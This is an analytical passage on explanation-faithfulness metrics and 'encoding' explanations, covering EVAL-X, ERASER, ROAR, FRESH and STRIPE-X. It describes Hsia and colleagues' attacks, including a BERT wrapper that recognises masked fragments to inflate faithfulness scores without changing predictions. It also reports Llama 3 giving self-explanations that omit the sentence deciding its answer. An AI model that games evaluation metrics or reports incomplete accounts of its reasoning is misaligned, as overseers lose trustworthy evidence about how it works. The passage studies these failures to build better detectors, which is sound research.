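Hsia and colleagues report that this attack escapes detection with 50 or more words, but by their rule it also escapes detection with one word. These results come from one evaluator and 200 reviews, so chance may explain why accuracy was lower with ten words than with one.

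They also tried the attack with one copy instead of four and scored it with four evaluators. With one word, EVAL-X accuracy averaged 82.1% but varied by ±11.0 points. We would expect the evaluators to agree more closely if the selected words had clearly expressed the label. The variation suggests that the copy often chose words because of quirks that only some of the evaluators shared.

A perfect evaluator wouldn't solve this problem, because accuracy depends only on which label is more probable. Most reviews, including favorable ones, probably contain a word that raises the probability of "negative" from 50% to 51%. A selector could show such a word whenever the classifier predicted "negative" and a similarly weak word for "positive" whenever it predicted "positive", and the evaluator's accuracy would be 92.5%.

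The log-likelihood score would expose this selector, because its explanations would score about −0.68, barely better than the −0.69 it would get by ignoring the review. A model that gave its answers a probability of 92.5% and was right that often would score −0.27. But Hsia and colleagues report only accuracy and AUROC, as Jethani and colleagues did in 2021. AUROC has the same weakness as accuracy because it depends only on how predictions are ranked.

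REAL-X's normal training resembles the second attack, because its selector learns to suit a predictor trained like EVAL-X. The main difference is that REAL-X rewards confident correct answers, so selecting a word that makes a difference of only one percentage point would add very little reward.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

ERASER's own scores use the original model instead of a separate evaluator. DeYoung and colleagues proposed them to measure whether a model relied on the words in an explanation. Let ŷ be the label that the model predicts from the full text, and P_m the probability that the model gives to it. Then

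sufficiency = P_m(ŷ | selected words) − P_m(ŷ | full text)

comprehensiveness = P_m(ŷ | full text) − P_m(ŷ | unselected words).

Higher is better for both in the version Hsia and colleagues use. DeYoung and colleagues subtract in the opposite order for sufficiency, so lower is better.

Sufficiency is close to Chen and colleagues' post-hoc accuracy, since both run the original model on the selected words. But sufficiency measures the change in probability, while post-hoc accuracy measures only whether the label stays the same. Comprehensiveness works like the removal version of ROAR without retraining.

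In an example from Hsia and colleagues, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The explanation selects "like" and "acting is great", which give a probability of 0.8 on their own. The remaining text, "I this movie. The", gives 0.4. Sufficiency is therefore 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

Fragments like "I this movie. The" don't resemble the reviews the model trained on, which is the old objection to scoring masked inputs with the original model. This difference also makes it easy for a program to tell fragments from full reviews.

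### A wrapper that recognizes fragments

Hsia and colleagues exploit this with a wrapper, a program around the classifier that controls how each input is handled. Its main part is a detector, a second BERT model that sorts inputs into five kinds: full reviews, selected words for a positive or a negative prediction, and leftover words for a positive or a negative prediction. They train a new detector for each explanation method, using the full training reviews and the two fragments the method makes from each.

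The wrapper passes full reviews to the original classifier and returns its answer. It gives "positive" a probability of 1 when it detects the words selected for that label, and 0 when it detects the words left over. In the example, sufficiency rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. These are the highest scores possible without changing the prediction for the full review, and they always add to 1.

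The table shows results on film reviews. Each explanation was the 10% of words that the method ranked highest. Attention ranks words by weights inside the network, and the random method highlights words without using the model.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
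| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 with and without the wrapper. On average across all datasets and methods, the detector recognized 99% of full texts, so the predictions and explanations stayed the same in nearly every case. Yet random highlights with the wrapper scored higher on comprehensiveness than every real method without it.

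Sufficiency barely changed for the three real methods because there was little room for improvement. Their original scores imply that the classifier gave its own label a probability of about 99% on full reviews, so sufficiency couldn't exceed about 0.01.

For the same reason, the 0.12 for random highlights can't be right. All four scores in that row also match those for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, so they were probably copied from there by mistake. Other datasets still support the conclusion. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.10 to 0.75, while the best method without the wrapper scored 0.31.

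The attack shows that changing how a model behaves on fragments can greatly change its scores, even when its behavior on real reviews stays the same. The attack requires control over the model, so it matters most when people submit their own models to a public ranking. Someone comparing explanation methods on one ordinary classifier doesn't have to worry about a wrapper, though the classifier may still respond to fragments in odd ways. The attack wouldn't affect EVAL-X, which never runs the explained model on masked text. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may fail with methods whose masked inputs look natural.

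### Whether the scores can serve as benchmarks

Hsia and colleagues conclude that neither the ERASER scores nor EVAL-X can serve as benchmarks. They don't expect a benchmark to capture everything people want from an explanation, but they require that serious efforts to raise the score lead to real improvements. They cite ImageNet, where researchers could reduce the error rate only by making real advances in computer vision. By this standard, calling the attacks unfair doesn't defend these metrics, because a benchmark is meant to encourage people to optimize the score.

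DeYoung and colleagues had claimed less for their scores. They preferred "results board" to "leaderboard", favored no single measure, and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

A score that is unreliable as a training target may still be useful for checking methods that weren't designed to do well on it. L2X's selector never trained against EVAL-X, so L2X's low score on handwritten digits remains good evidence of a code. This argument is weaker for REAL-X because of how its selector trains.

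### Selective evidence and codes

Whether the first attack exposes a flaw in EVAL-X is also debatable. EVAL-X is supposed to catch selections that signal the label through features that don't predict it, such as selecting a period to signal "positive". But "awful" does predict a negative review, regardless of what selected it. On this view, the attack selects real but one-sided evidence, which should get a high score from EVAL-X.

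The reply has some merit, but one-sided selection also adds information, which makes the explanation a code for the label as well as selective evidence. Suppose 100 reviews contain "awful", of which 80 are negative and 20 positive, and the classifier labels them all correctly. The selector shows "awful" for the 80 negative reviews and a favorable word for the 20 positive ones. A reader who knows only that a review contains "awful" should give "negative" a probability of 80%. A reader who is shown "awful" and knows how the selector works should give it 100%, because the selector would have shown a favorable word instead if the review were positive.

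Puli and colleagues credit Hsia and colleagues with identifying this kind of encoding and illustrate it with film reviews. One type of review starts with "My day was terrible, but the movie was" and ends with a verdict on the film. Another starts with the verdict, which may also be "terrible". When a review of the first type calls the film "not great", the selector picks "terrible" from the remark about the day, because that word more strongly suggests a bad review. The reader then gets the right label from a word that doesn't describe the film.

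The results with 100 words suggest that selection matters in practice too. EVAL-X's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the classifier's and hardly varied between evaluators. The simplest explanation is that EVAL-X repeated the classifier's label for nearly every review, including most of the 15 that the classifier got wrong. If so, the selector found enough evidence in those reviews to support the wrong label.

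A better test would be to choose one of the two labels at random for each review and show EVAL-X the words in the review most typical of that label. If EVAL-X usually predicted the random label, its accuracy in the original attack would mostly reflect the classifier's answer, which the selector already had, rather than the balance of evidence in the review. If EVAL-X often predicted the other label, there would be a stronger case that the words selected in the original attack were real evidence.

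This matters more if the explanation is meant to describe the classifier than if it is meant to describe the data. Words typical of negative reviews give some information about the data, which is closer to what EVAL-X measures, but almost none about the classifier, because the selector never examines how the classifier reached its prediction. The second attack is harder to defend for either purpose, since it can pick a meaningless word that the evaluator happens to misclassify.

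### High scores and the best score

Puli and colleagues respond to the attacks by proving that an explanation doesn't encode if its EVAL-X log-likelihood score is the best possible, rather than just high. In the example with "awful", an ideal evaluator gives "negative" a probability of 80% for each of the 80 negative reviews. It classifies them all correctly, but its log-likelihood score is −0.22, compared with 0 for a prediction from the full review.

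Hsia and colleagues describe their attacks as achieving optimal scores. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover the metrics they use, accuracy and AUROC. But the theorem gives limited practical protection. Users rarely know the best possible score, and an explanation limited to ten words may be unable to reach it. They have to choose between explanations with imperfect scores, and the one that encodes may score higher.

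### Two definitions of encoding

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of encoding. Hsia and colleagues define it by how the explanation was produced. For them, an explanation encodes a prediction if the selector uses the predicted label and has no other access to the model. Puli and colleagues define it by what the selection reveals, as a form of conditional dependence. For them, an explanation encodes if learning that the selector chose certain features changes the probability of the label when we already know those features' values.

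Both definitions count the height and hair color code as encoding, but they can disagree about the first attack. Suppose "awful" appeared in every negative review and no positive one, and "superb" in every positive review and no negative one. A selector that looked up the predicted label and showed the matching word would encode by Hsia and colleagues' definition but not by Puli and colleagues', because the word already determines the label, so the selection adds no information. In real reviews, where words predict the label less reliably, the attack would usually encode by both definitions.

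The definition based on conditional dependence also covers selectors that never use a predicted label. In the simulated data, for example, a selector could read the switch feature, hide it, and show only the features used in the formula that applies.

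## Three binary variables and a definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues study a selector of this kind in an example small enough to work out by hand, with three independent features, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, the label equals b with probability 0.9. The switch feature c determines which of the other two is relevant.

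The selector reads c, shows a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, and always hides c. Similarly, the selector in the chest pain example used the troponin result to choose between showing heart images and a chest X-ray, but never showed the troponin result.

Suppose a = 0 and b = 1. If c = 0, the selector shows that b is 1, and the label is 1 with probability 90%. If c = 1, it shows that a is 0, and the label is 1 with probability 10%. The explanation changes to match the more likely label even though a and b stay the same. Someone who sees only the explanations can't tell why, because c never appears in them.

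To measure how much the selection adds, suppose we know only that a = 1. There is a 50% chance that c = 1, in which case the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Otherwise the label follows b, which we don't know, so the probability is 0.5. Averaging the two cases gives

p(y = 1 | a = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

If we also know that the selector chose to show a, we can infer that c = 1, and the probability rises to 0.9.

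### Dependence between the label and the selection

Let E_S equal 1 if the selector chooses the subset S and 0 otherwise. Anyone who receives an explanation learns the values x_S and that E_S = 1. Puli and colleagues define an explanation as encoding if the label still depends on E_S once we know x_S. This dependence must hold for explanations that occur with positive probability, but that probability can be very small.

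They prove that the definition is equivalent to two conditions that must hold together:

1. The values don't guarantee the selection, so p(E_S = 1 | x_S) is less than 1.
2. The selection changes the probability of the label, so p(y | x_S, E_S = 1) differs from p(y | x_S, E_S = 0).

The example meets both conditions. When a = 1, the selector has a 50% chance of showing a. The label is then 1 with probability 0.9 if the selector shows a and 0.5 if it doesn't.

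If the selector also showed c, the first condition would fail. A reader who saw a = 1 and c = 1 would already know which features the selector would show, so the selection would add no information. The first condition also fails for a selector that always shows the same features.

The second condition allows a selector to make arbitrary choices. Suppose we add a fourth feature, d, a coin flip unrelated to the label, and the selector shows a if d = 1 and b if d = 0. Nobody could predict the selection from the value shown, but the selection carries no information about the label, so the explanation doesn't encode. Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition for a selector without leakage is stricter, and the coin-flip selector violates it because it reveals the hidden value of d.

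The definition assumes that the selector uses only the input. Label leakage comes from selectors that also use the true label, and Puli and colleagues leave extending the definition to those selectors for future work.

### What you see is what you get

If an explanation doesn't encode, then for practically every input

p(y | x_S, E_S = 1) = p(y | x_S).

Puli and colleagues call this the "what you see is what you get" property. The left side is the best prediction from the explanation, including which features were selected, and the right side is the best prediction from the values alone. When the two are equal, a reader can judge what the values predict without knowing how the selector works. In the example they are 0.9 and 0.7, so a reader who attributed the 0.9 to a alone would overestimate how much it predicts.

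The property also limits which features a selector can hide. If a hidden feature influences the selection in a way that gives information about the label, the label depends on the selection and the explanation encodes. The selector can avoid this by showing the feature, as it would by adding c in the example.

A non-encoding selection gives no extra information about the label, but it can still hide an informative feature that the selector used. Puli and colleagues' summary, that non-encoding explanations contain all the informative inputs used to produce them, is therefore slightly too strong. Suppose the label always equals a feature h, and the selector compares h with a coin flip, showing one meaningless feature if they match and another if they differ. The selection depends on h and hides it, but a match is equally likely whichever label is correct, so the explanation doesn't encode.

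A non-encoding explanation isn't necessarily useful. A selector that always shows c never encodes, but c alone doesn't help predict the label.

### Codes based on position, prediction and an omitted switch

Puli and colleagues use the definition to bring together three types of encoding that earlier researchers had described separately. Small changes to the example produce all three.

A selector can encode the label in the position of the feature it shows. Suppose there are two more features, d and e, that are pure noise. The selector works out the more likely label from a, b and c, then shows d if that label is 1 and e if it is 0. Knowing the value of d leaves the probability that the label is 1 at 0.5, but knowing whether the selector showed d changes it to 0.9 if it did and 0.1 if it didn't. The height and hair color code and the punctuation code both work this way.

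**Prediction.** The selector works out the more likely label, then shows the single feature whose value most strongly suggests it. If a and b tie, it shows a, so it shows b only when a and b differ and c = 0. When the selector shows a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. When a is 1 but isn't shown, b and c are both 0, and the label is 1 with probability only 0.1. The explanation therefore encodes, even though the value shown always favors the more likely label. Hsia and colleagues exploited this type of encoding when they picked words typical of the predicted label.

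**Omitted switch.** In the original example, the selector uses c but hides it. Puli and colleagues call this marginal encoding. In their general version, a switch determines which of two sets of features applies, and the selector shows that set. The selector encodes if the values shown don't reveal the switch's setting and the label's probabilities given those values depend on that setting.

A selector can therefore omit a switch without encoding if the values it shows reveal the switch's setting. Puli and colleagues seem to overlook this when they argue that attention, the weights a network gives to different parts of its input, can produce encoding explanations. In their worked example, the highest attention weight falls on the first feature when the switch is on and on the second when it is off. But the first feature is 1 or 2 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off, so a reader who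 sees a 1 or a 2 knows the switch is on. The explanation meets neither condition of their definition of encoding. Attention could still encode in a similar example where the same values occurred in both settings.

### Scores for five explanations

All the probabilities in the three-feature example are known, so we can calculate what an ideal predictor would score. With the full input, the predictor gives the more likely label a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its log-likelihood score, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

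0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325.

A predictor trained on the selector's output gets the same score from the encoding explanation, because it learns that the label matches the value shown 90% of the time. EVAL-X trains on random masks, so it gives that label a probability of only 0.7. It is still right 90% of the time, so its score is

0.9 log 0.7 + 0.1 log 0.3 = −0.441.

If the selector always shows a, the label matches a only 70% of the time, so both predictors score 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = −0.611. If it always shows c, both predictors do no better than chance and score log 0.5 = −0.693.

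The table compares these explanations and one that shows both c and the relevant feature. The "remove" column gives the score of a predictor trained on what the selector left out. Lower scores are better in that column, and higher scores are better in the others.

| Explanation | Encodes | Keep and retrain | Remove and retrain | EVAL-X | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | No | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.33 | 90% |
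| Relevant feature and c | No | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.33 | 90% |
| Relevant feature only | Yes | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.44 | 90% |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.61 | 70% |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.51 | −0.69 | 50% |

Only the EVAL-X log-likelihood score separates the encoding explanation from the two above it.

### Why ROAR and FRESH fail weak detection

Puli and colleagues propose two standards for a score. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. Any strong detector is also a weak one, because an explanation that shows the whole input never encodes and so outscores every explanation that does.

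A single counterexample is enough to show that a score isn't a weak detector, and the three-feature example provides one for ROAR. Hooker and colleagues' removal test rewards an explanation when a model retrained without the selected features predicts poorly. The proof that the encoding explanation gets the best possible score has three steps:

1. When c = 1, the selector removes a. The retrained model still has b and c, but the label now depends only on a, so b can't help.
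2. When c = 0, the selector removes b. The model has a and c, and a can't help.
3. The value of c doesn't help either, because the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both settings.

The retrained model's predictions are therefore no better than chance, which gives a score of −0.69. Removing the whole input would give the same score, so no explanation can score better. The retrained model still receives the switch, but the switch is useless without the feature it makes relevant.

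The removal test fails here because the leftover features can't predict the label, with or without the mask. The mask reveals c, but the model already receives c as an input, so this result doesn't depend on the model learning a code from the mask. Keep-and-retrain fails for the more familiar reason that the retrained model learns what the selection means.

The same proof covers FRESH as Puli and colleagues describe it, and the conclusion also holds for Jain and colleagues' actual classifier, which receives only the selected text. Suppose the classifier receives a bare 0 or 1, with no indication of whether it came from a or b. The label matches that value 90% of the time in the training data, so the classifier scores −0.33, the same as with the full input. Leaving out the mask therefore isn't enough to prevent encoding, because the selector always shows the relevant feature, which makes the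 bare value more predictive than either a or b alone.

The proof shows that an encoding explanation can get the best possible score on either ROAR or FRESH. It doesn't show how often either test would favor encoding explanations on real data.

### Why EVAL-X passes

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode. Their theorem assumes an ideal evaluator that gives the exact p(y | x_S) for every subset S of features.

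An explanation's EVAL-X score falls short of the best possible score by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S). For the encoding explanation in the example, this shortfall is 0.116, the difference between −0.325 and −0.441. For an explanation with the best score, the average divergence is zero, so for practically every input the values shown give the same label probabilities as the full input.

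Now take all the inputs for which the selector shows the same subset with the same values. Each has the label probabilities p(y | x_S), so the group as a whole does too, and p(y | x_S, E_S = 1) = p(y | x_S). There are two possibilities:

- If those values always lead to the same selection, the first condition for encoding fails.
- If they sometimes lead to a different selection, p(y | x_S) is a weighted average of the probabilities with E_S = 1 and with E_S = 0. Since the average equals the first of these, it must equal the second as well. The selection then makes no difference, and the second condition fails.

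Either way, the explanation doesn't encode.

The best score doesn't require the selector to show the switch for every input. If a and b are both 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 whatever c is. A selector could show a and b when they agree, and show c with the relevant feature when they differ. This selector scores −0.33 and doesn't encode, but it hides c half the time. Ellinson and colleagues' theorem about omitted switches excludes such cases by assuming that the label depends on the switch whatever values the other features take. The assumption is safe for the simulated benchmark with eleven features, where the two formulas almost never give exactly the same probability. In other data, an explanation that omits the switch doesn't necessarily encode.

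### What happens when only one feature is allowed

EVAL-X is not a strong detector. Puli and colleagues prove this by showing that the encoding explanation scores −0.44, higher than the −0.69 for always showing c, which doesn't encode. The encoding explanation also scores higher than always showing a, at −0.61, which is a harder comparison because a does help predict the label.

This matters because users usually limit the number of features. Puli and colleagues also prove that if the limit is one, the encoding explanation has the best EVAL-X score available. When c = 1, there are three choices:

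- Showing a scores −0.44.
- Showing b also scores −0.44 if it equals a, but −1.12 if it doesn't, because b then points to the wrong label.
- Showing c scores −0.69.

Showing a is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and the same is true of b when c = 0. If a and b are equal, the selector can show either without changing the score, so several selectors reach −0.44. All of them encode, because they must still use c to choose between a and b when the two differ.

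A non-encoding explanation with one feature can score at most −0.61, because its score can't benefit from the selection and a or b alone can predict the label with probability 0.7 at best. Choosing the one-feature explanation with the highest EVAL-X score therefore means choosing one that encodes.

A penalty on each feature can have the same effect as a fixed limit. Adding c to the relevant feature raises the score by 0.116. If the penalty per feature is larger than that, a selector trained to maximize the EVAL-X score minus the penalty should leave c out. If it is larger than 0.252, the selector should show nothing. These figures help explain another assumption in Ellinson and colleagues' theorem, that the penalty is small enough that maximizing the intended goal still means selecting every important feature. With a larger penalty, hiding the switch can score higher even under the intended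 goal, and random masks or random replacement values wouldn't prevent this.

### Ninety percent either way

The encoding explanation has an EVAL-X accuracy of 90%, the same as the full input, even though the evaluator gives the more likely label a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9. AUROC doesn't distinguish the two either, since it is 0.90 for both.

EVAL-X therefore fails even weak detection if we use accuracy or AUROC as the score. Puli and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where several encoding explanations tied with the best possible result on both measures. An encoding explanation that shows only noise features would do badly on both, since EVAL-X could do no better than guess. Accuracy and AUROC are more likely to miss explanations that show relevant values but leave out the reason for choosing them.

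Hsia and colleagues' ten-point rule doesn't solve this problem, because accuracy doesn't drop from the method's own predictor to EVAL-X. The log-likelihood does fall, from −0.33 to −0.44.

### Is strong detection too much to ask?

A strong detector has to rank an explanation that always shows c above one that shows the relevant feature, even though c by itself predicts nothing. In the chest pain example, it would have to rank an explanation that always shows the patient's hair color above one that shows heart images or a chest X-ray, whichever is relevant. This seems perverse if the score is supposed to measure usefulness, because only the second explanation would help a doctor who wants to know which test to look at for this patient.

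The case for strong detection is that an uninformative explanation is easier to recognize than a misleading one. The EVAL-X score of a non-encoding explanation can't be lower than the score for ignoring the input, which is −0.69 here. Always showing c scores exactly −0.69, so a user can see that it is worthless. The encoding explanation scores −0.44, and a user can't tell from that score that anything is missing. A researcher might conclude that a and b are the only features that matter, stop recording c, and then no longer know which of the two to use.

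The demand is harder to defend for explanations that encode only occasionally. Suppose a selector shows c and the relevant feature for 999 of every 1,000 inputs and leaves out c for the other one. It still encodes, because the definition requires only a nonzero chance of encoding. Its EVAL-X score is almost the best possible, but a strong detector would have to rank it below a selector that always shows c. Trained selectors are rarely perfect, so many good explanations may encode slightly.

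Strong detection therefore makes more sense for screening explanations than for ranking them by quality. A user could first set aside explanations that encode to any serious extent, then compare the rest by EVAL-X score. Puli and colleagues construct a score for this purpose by subtracting an encoding penalty from the EVAL-X score. When every good explanation of a given size fails the screen, the size limit may be the problem. In the three-feature example, allowing a second feature lets the selector show c as well, which ends the encoding and raises the EVAL-X score from −0.44 to −0.33.

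## Animal photographs, Llama 3 and a score that penalizes encoding

Puli and colleagues developed a score called STRIPE-X, for "strongly information-penalized evaluator", to screen out encoding. It is the EVAL-X score minus a multiple of the information that the selection adds about the label. They tested it on simulated data, photographs of cats and dogs, and words that the language model Llama 3 picked from short film reviews.

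### What the penalty measures

With E_S again marking whether the selector chose the subset S, the score is

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × average of I(E_S; y | x_S),

where α is a weight that the user sets. The last term is the mutual information between the selection and the label for someone who already knows the values, averaged over the explanations that the selector produces. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode.

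In the three-feature example, suppose the selector shows that a is 1. The value alone gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, so the entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, is 0.611 nats. Also learning whether the selector chose a changes the probability to 0.9 if it did (entropy 0.325) or 0.5 if it didn't (entropy 0.693). The two cases are equally likely, so knowing the selection reduces the entropy by an average of 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats. The other possible explanations give the same figure by symmetry.

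With a weight of 20, the encoding explanation's STRIPE-X score is −0.441 − 20 × 0.102 = −2.48. The explanation that always shows a and the one that always shows c receive no penalty, so their scores stay at −0.61 and −0.69, and they now rank above the encoding explanation.

### How large the weight has to be

The penalty is zero for a non-encoding explanation, so its score never falls below the score for ignoring the input, which is −0.69 when two labels are equally common. An encoding explanation always has a positive penalty, so its score drops below that level if the penalty's weight is large enough. This is essentially the whole proof that STRIPE-X can strongly detect encoding. In the three-feature example, any weight above 2.5 is enough.

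However, the weight required depends on the explanation, because the penalty can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the selector that leaves out c for only one input in 1,000 picks those inputs using an unrelated noise feature. The penalty before weighting is about 0.00000006 nats, so the weight would have to exceed six million. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient weight exists for each pair of explanations, but not that a single weight works for every pair.

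This may not matter much, since with a moderate weight such a nearly perfect explanation still ranks above a useless one. But it affects how to read the score. If the estimates are accurate, a score below the threshold proves encoding at any weight, while a score above it may only mean that the weight was too small.

### Guessing the selection from the label

Real data doesn't come with the probabilities that the penalty requires. Puli and colleagues estimate it using the fact that mutual information is symmetric. If the selection helps to predict the label, the label helps to predict the selection by the same amount. Their procedure has three steps:

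1. Train a classifier to predict whether the selector chose S, given the values in S. It trains on all inputs, including those for which the selector chose something else, and sees each one both with the true label and with a blank in its place.
2. For each explanation, draw a few labels from the EVAL-X model's prediction.
3. Measure how far each drawn label moves the classifier's prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and average the results.

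When a is 1 in the three-feature example, an ideal classifier gives a 50% chance that the selector chose a. Learning that the label is 1 raises this to 64%, a divergence of 0.041. Learning that the label is 0 lowers it to 17%, a divergence of 0.243. Labels 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the average divergence is 0.102, as before.

The second step can't use the recorded labels, because they belong to inputs for which the selector chose S. In the example, 90% of those labels would be 1, but the formula requires 70%.

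The score detects encoding with a classifier that learns the selector's habits, the same kind of learning that was the weakness of keep-and-retrain. The drawback is that each explanation method needs a newly trained classifier. Puli and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this, in which a generative model fills in the hidden features and the selector runs again on the completed inputs. One generative model can work for every selector, but it has to produce realistic inputs. They used the classifier in their experiments.

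### Cats, dogs and a colored patch

For the photograph test, Puli and colleagues built images from four patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The two left patches show either blue or red, and each right patch shows a cat or a dog. The label is the top animal if the color is blue and the bottom animal if it is red, so the color is a switch feature. They used 8,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

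The table compares two explanations that don't encode with three that do. The ROAR column gives the retrained model's loss after the selected patches are removed, so higher is better in all three score columns. The last column is the penalty before weighting, calculated from the difference between the EVAL-X and STRIPE-X scores.

| Explanation | What it shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X | Penalty |
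|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Color and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.002 |
| Fixed | Always the bottom animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 |
| Position code | Top color patch for one label, bottom one for the other | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 | 0.263 |
| Prediction code | The patch that best supports the predicted label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 | 0.045 |
| Omitted switch | The relevant animal without the color | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 | 0.023 |

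ROAR doesn't distinguish two of the encoding explanations from the optimal one. EVAL-X ranks the optimal explanation first, but it ranks the same two encoding explanations above the fixed one. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69 and both the optimal and fixed explanations above it.

The scores rank the explanations correctly, but the estimates are poor. If the networks could always recognize the animals, the optimal explanation would have an EVAL-X score of 0, because the color and the relevant animal determine the label. The explanation that omits the color would have an EVAL-X score of −0.29 and a penalty of 0.216, for a STRIPE-X score of −4.6. The estimated penalty was only about a tenth of 0.216. One likely reason is that the classifier can't detect that the label matches the animal unless it can tell cats from dogs in a small patch. When it fails to detect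 encoding, the penalty shrinks and STRIPE-X becomes nearly the same as EVAL-X.

The choice of weight therefore matters. With a weight of 10, the explanation that omits the color would have scored −0.64 and passed the threshold, though it would still have ranked below the fixed one. Puli and colleagues set the weight to 20 in every experiment because this put the known encoding explanations below the known non-encoding ones. That is a reasonable way to choose it, but it means the photograph results aren't independent evidence that 20 will suit other data.

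Raising the weight as a precaution also multiplies estimation errors. The optimal explanation's true penalty is zero, but the estimate of 0.002 lowered its score by 0.04. An error of 0.018 would have pushed the score below the threshold, and that error is smaller than the penalty of 0.023 estimated for the explanation that does omit the switch. Reporting the EVAL-X score and the penalty separately would avoid the need for a weight, but users would then have to decide how large a penalty to tolerate.

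### REAL-X with room for one patch

On the simulated benchmark with eleven features, REAL-X was penalized for each extra feature but had no fixed limit, and it always included the switch. On the animal photographs, Puli and colleagues allowed it only one of the four patches, and for every image it chose the relevant animal and left out the color, as the omitted-switch explanation does.

They found similar results on two simulated datasets with five features, two of them pure noise, where REAL-X could show only one feature. Its choices matched the omitted-switch explanation on at least 80% of inputs. They searched directly for the feature with the highest predictive score here, so a poorly trained selector can't be the cause. Where the two candidate features agree, showing either gives the same score, which may be why some choices didn't match.

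Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage. Its random masks do stop the predictor from learning what a selection means, but a limit of one patch leaves no room to include a switch as well. A limit of two would at least have permitted the optimal explanation.

### Llama 3 and the reversed adjectives

The last experiment used a selector that nobody had designed to encode. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 two-sentence reviews from a template. The first sentence describes the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, as in "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". The second sentence is the switch that determines which adjective applies to the film, and it reads either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives".

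They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for the words it based that answer on. When the review above ended with "that is it", Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the ending reversed the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

The selections had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and a penalty of 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was −0.497 − 20 × 0.114 = −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. This result is much less sensitive to the weight and the penalty than the result for the photographs. Any weight above 1.7 would put the score below the threshold, and with a weight of 20 the score would stay below it even if the penalty were overestimated by a factor of eleven.

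The result's implications for Llama 3 are less clear. The model was instructed to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select "as few words as possible". A person given both instructions might well answer "hollow". But the prompt also included two worked examples explaining how the second sentence determines the sentiment, so the model had been told that this sentence mattered. The experiment shows that the selections encode, but not that Llama 3 would leave out the second sentence if asked only for a complete list.

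The omission could still do harm because, as Puli and colleagues point out, researchers use language models' explanations to train smaller models. A small model trained on these selections might rely only on adjectives and ignore the sentence that reverses them.

The score also leaves out some reviews. Puli and colleagues kept only the 8,136 reviews with one of the five most common selections and computed the score on 1,017 of them. The other 1,864 had rarer selections, and a classifier can't learn much about a selection it has seen only a few times. We don't know whether the explanations for those reviews were better or worse. Even if the 70% omission rate applies only to the reviews they kept, the omission affected at least 57% of the full set.

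Rare selections would be a much bigger obstacle with ordinary text. The template always puts each adjective in the same position, so a handful of selections covers most reviews. If a selector picks ten words from a real review of several hundred, almost every selection is unique, so the classifier can learn only by generalizing across similar selections. The generative version avoids this problem, but it would need to write plausible reviews around ten fixed words and then run the language model on each one.

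### Words chosen by newer models

Llama 3 was released in 2024, and newer models might select words better. Recent studies mostly check language models' selections by deleting, masking or editing the chosen words, and these checks can miss an omitted switch. If we delete "hollow" from the review above, the model loses the adjective it relied on, so its prediction should change a lot. The explanation would pass this check for the same reason that encoding explanations can pass ROAR.

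Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral on sentences from film reviews and news articles about forced labor. Masking the words that a model had selected reduced its confidence in its answer at least as much as masking words that people had selected. They masked the most influential of the selected words first, and the effect was weaker when they masked the words in random order. The results suggest that the models selected words that influenced their answers, but not that they selected all such words.

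Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *From Scoring to Explanations*. They asked nine open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, to rate the feedback that teachers gave in mathematics lessons. They then asked each model to name the ten sentences in the transcript that had most influenced its rating. Deleting these sentences typically changed the ratings less than deleting the ten that SHAP picked for smaller, specially trained models. Different models produced the two sets of ratings, so this comparison alone doesn't show which explanations were better. But SHAP's sentences also affected the ratings of models they hadn't been picked for, while the sentences that the language models named had limited and inconsistent effects.

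Another way to test a model is to ask it to edit the text so that its own decision would change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do this more successfully. It also found that one style of prompt, which guided the model with a rationale, produced edits that looked more like human reasoning but changed its decision less often. Even a successful edit may not reveal the switch, because replacing "hollow" with "superb" would change the sentiment without changing the second sentence.

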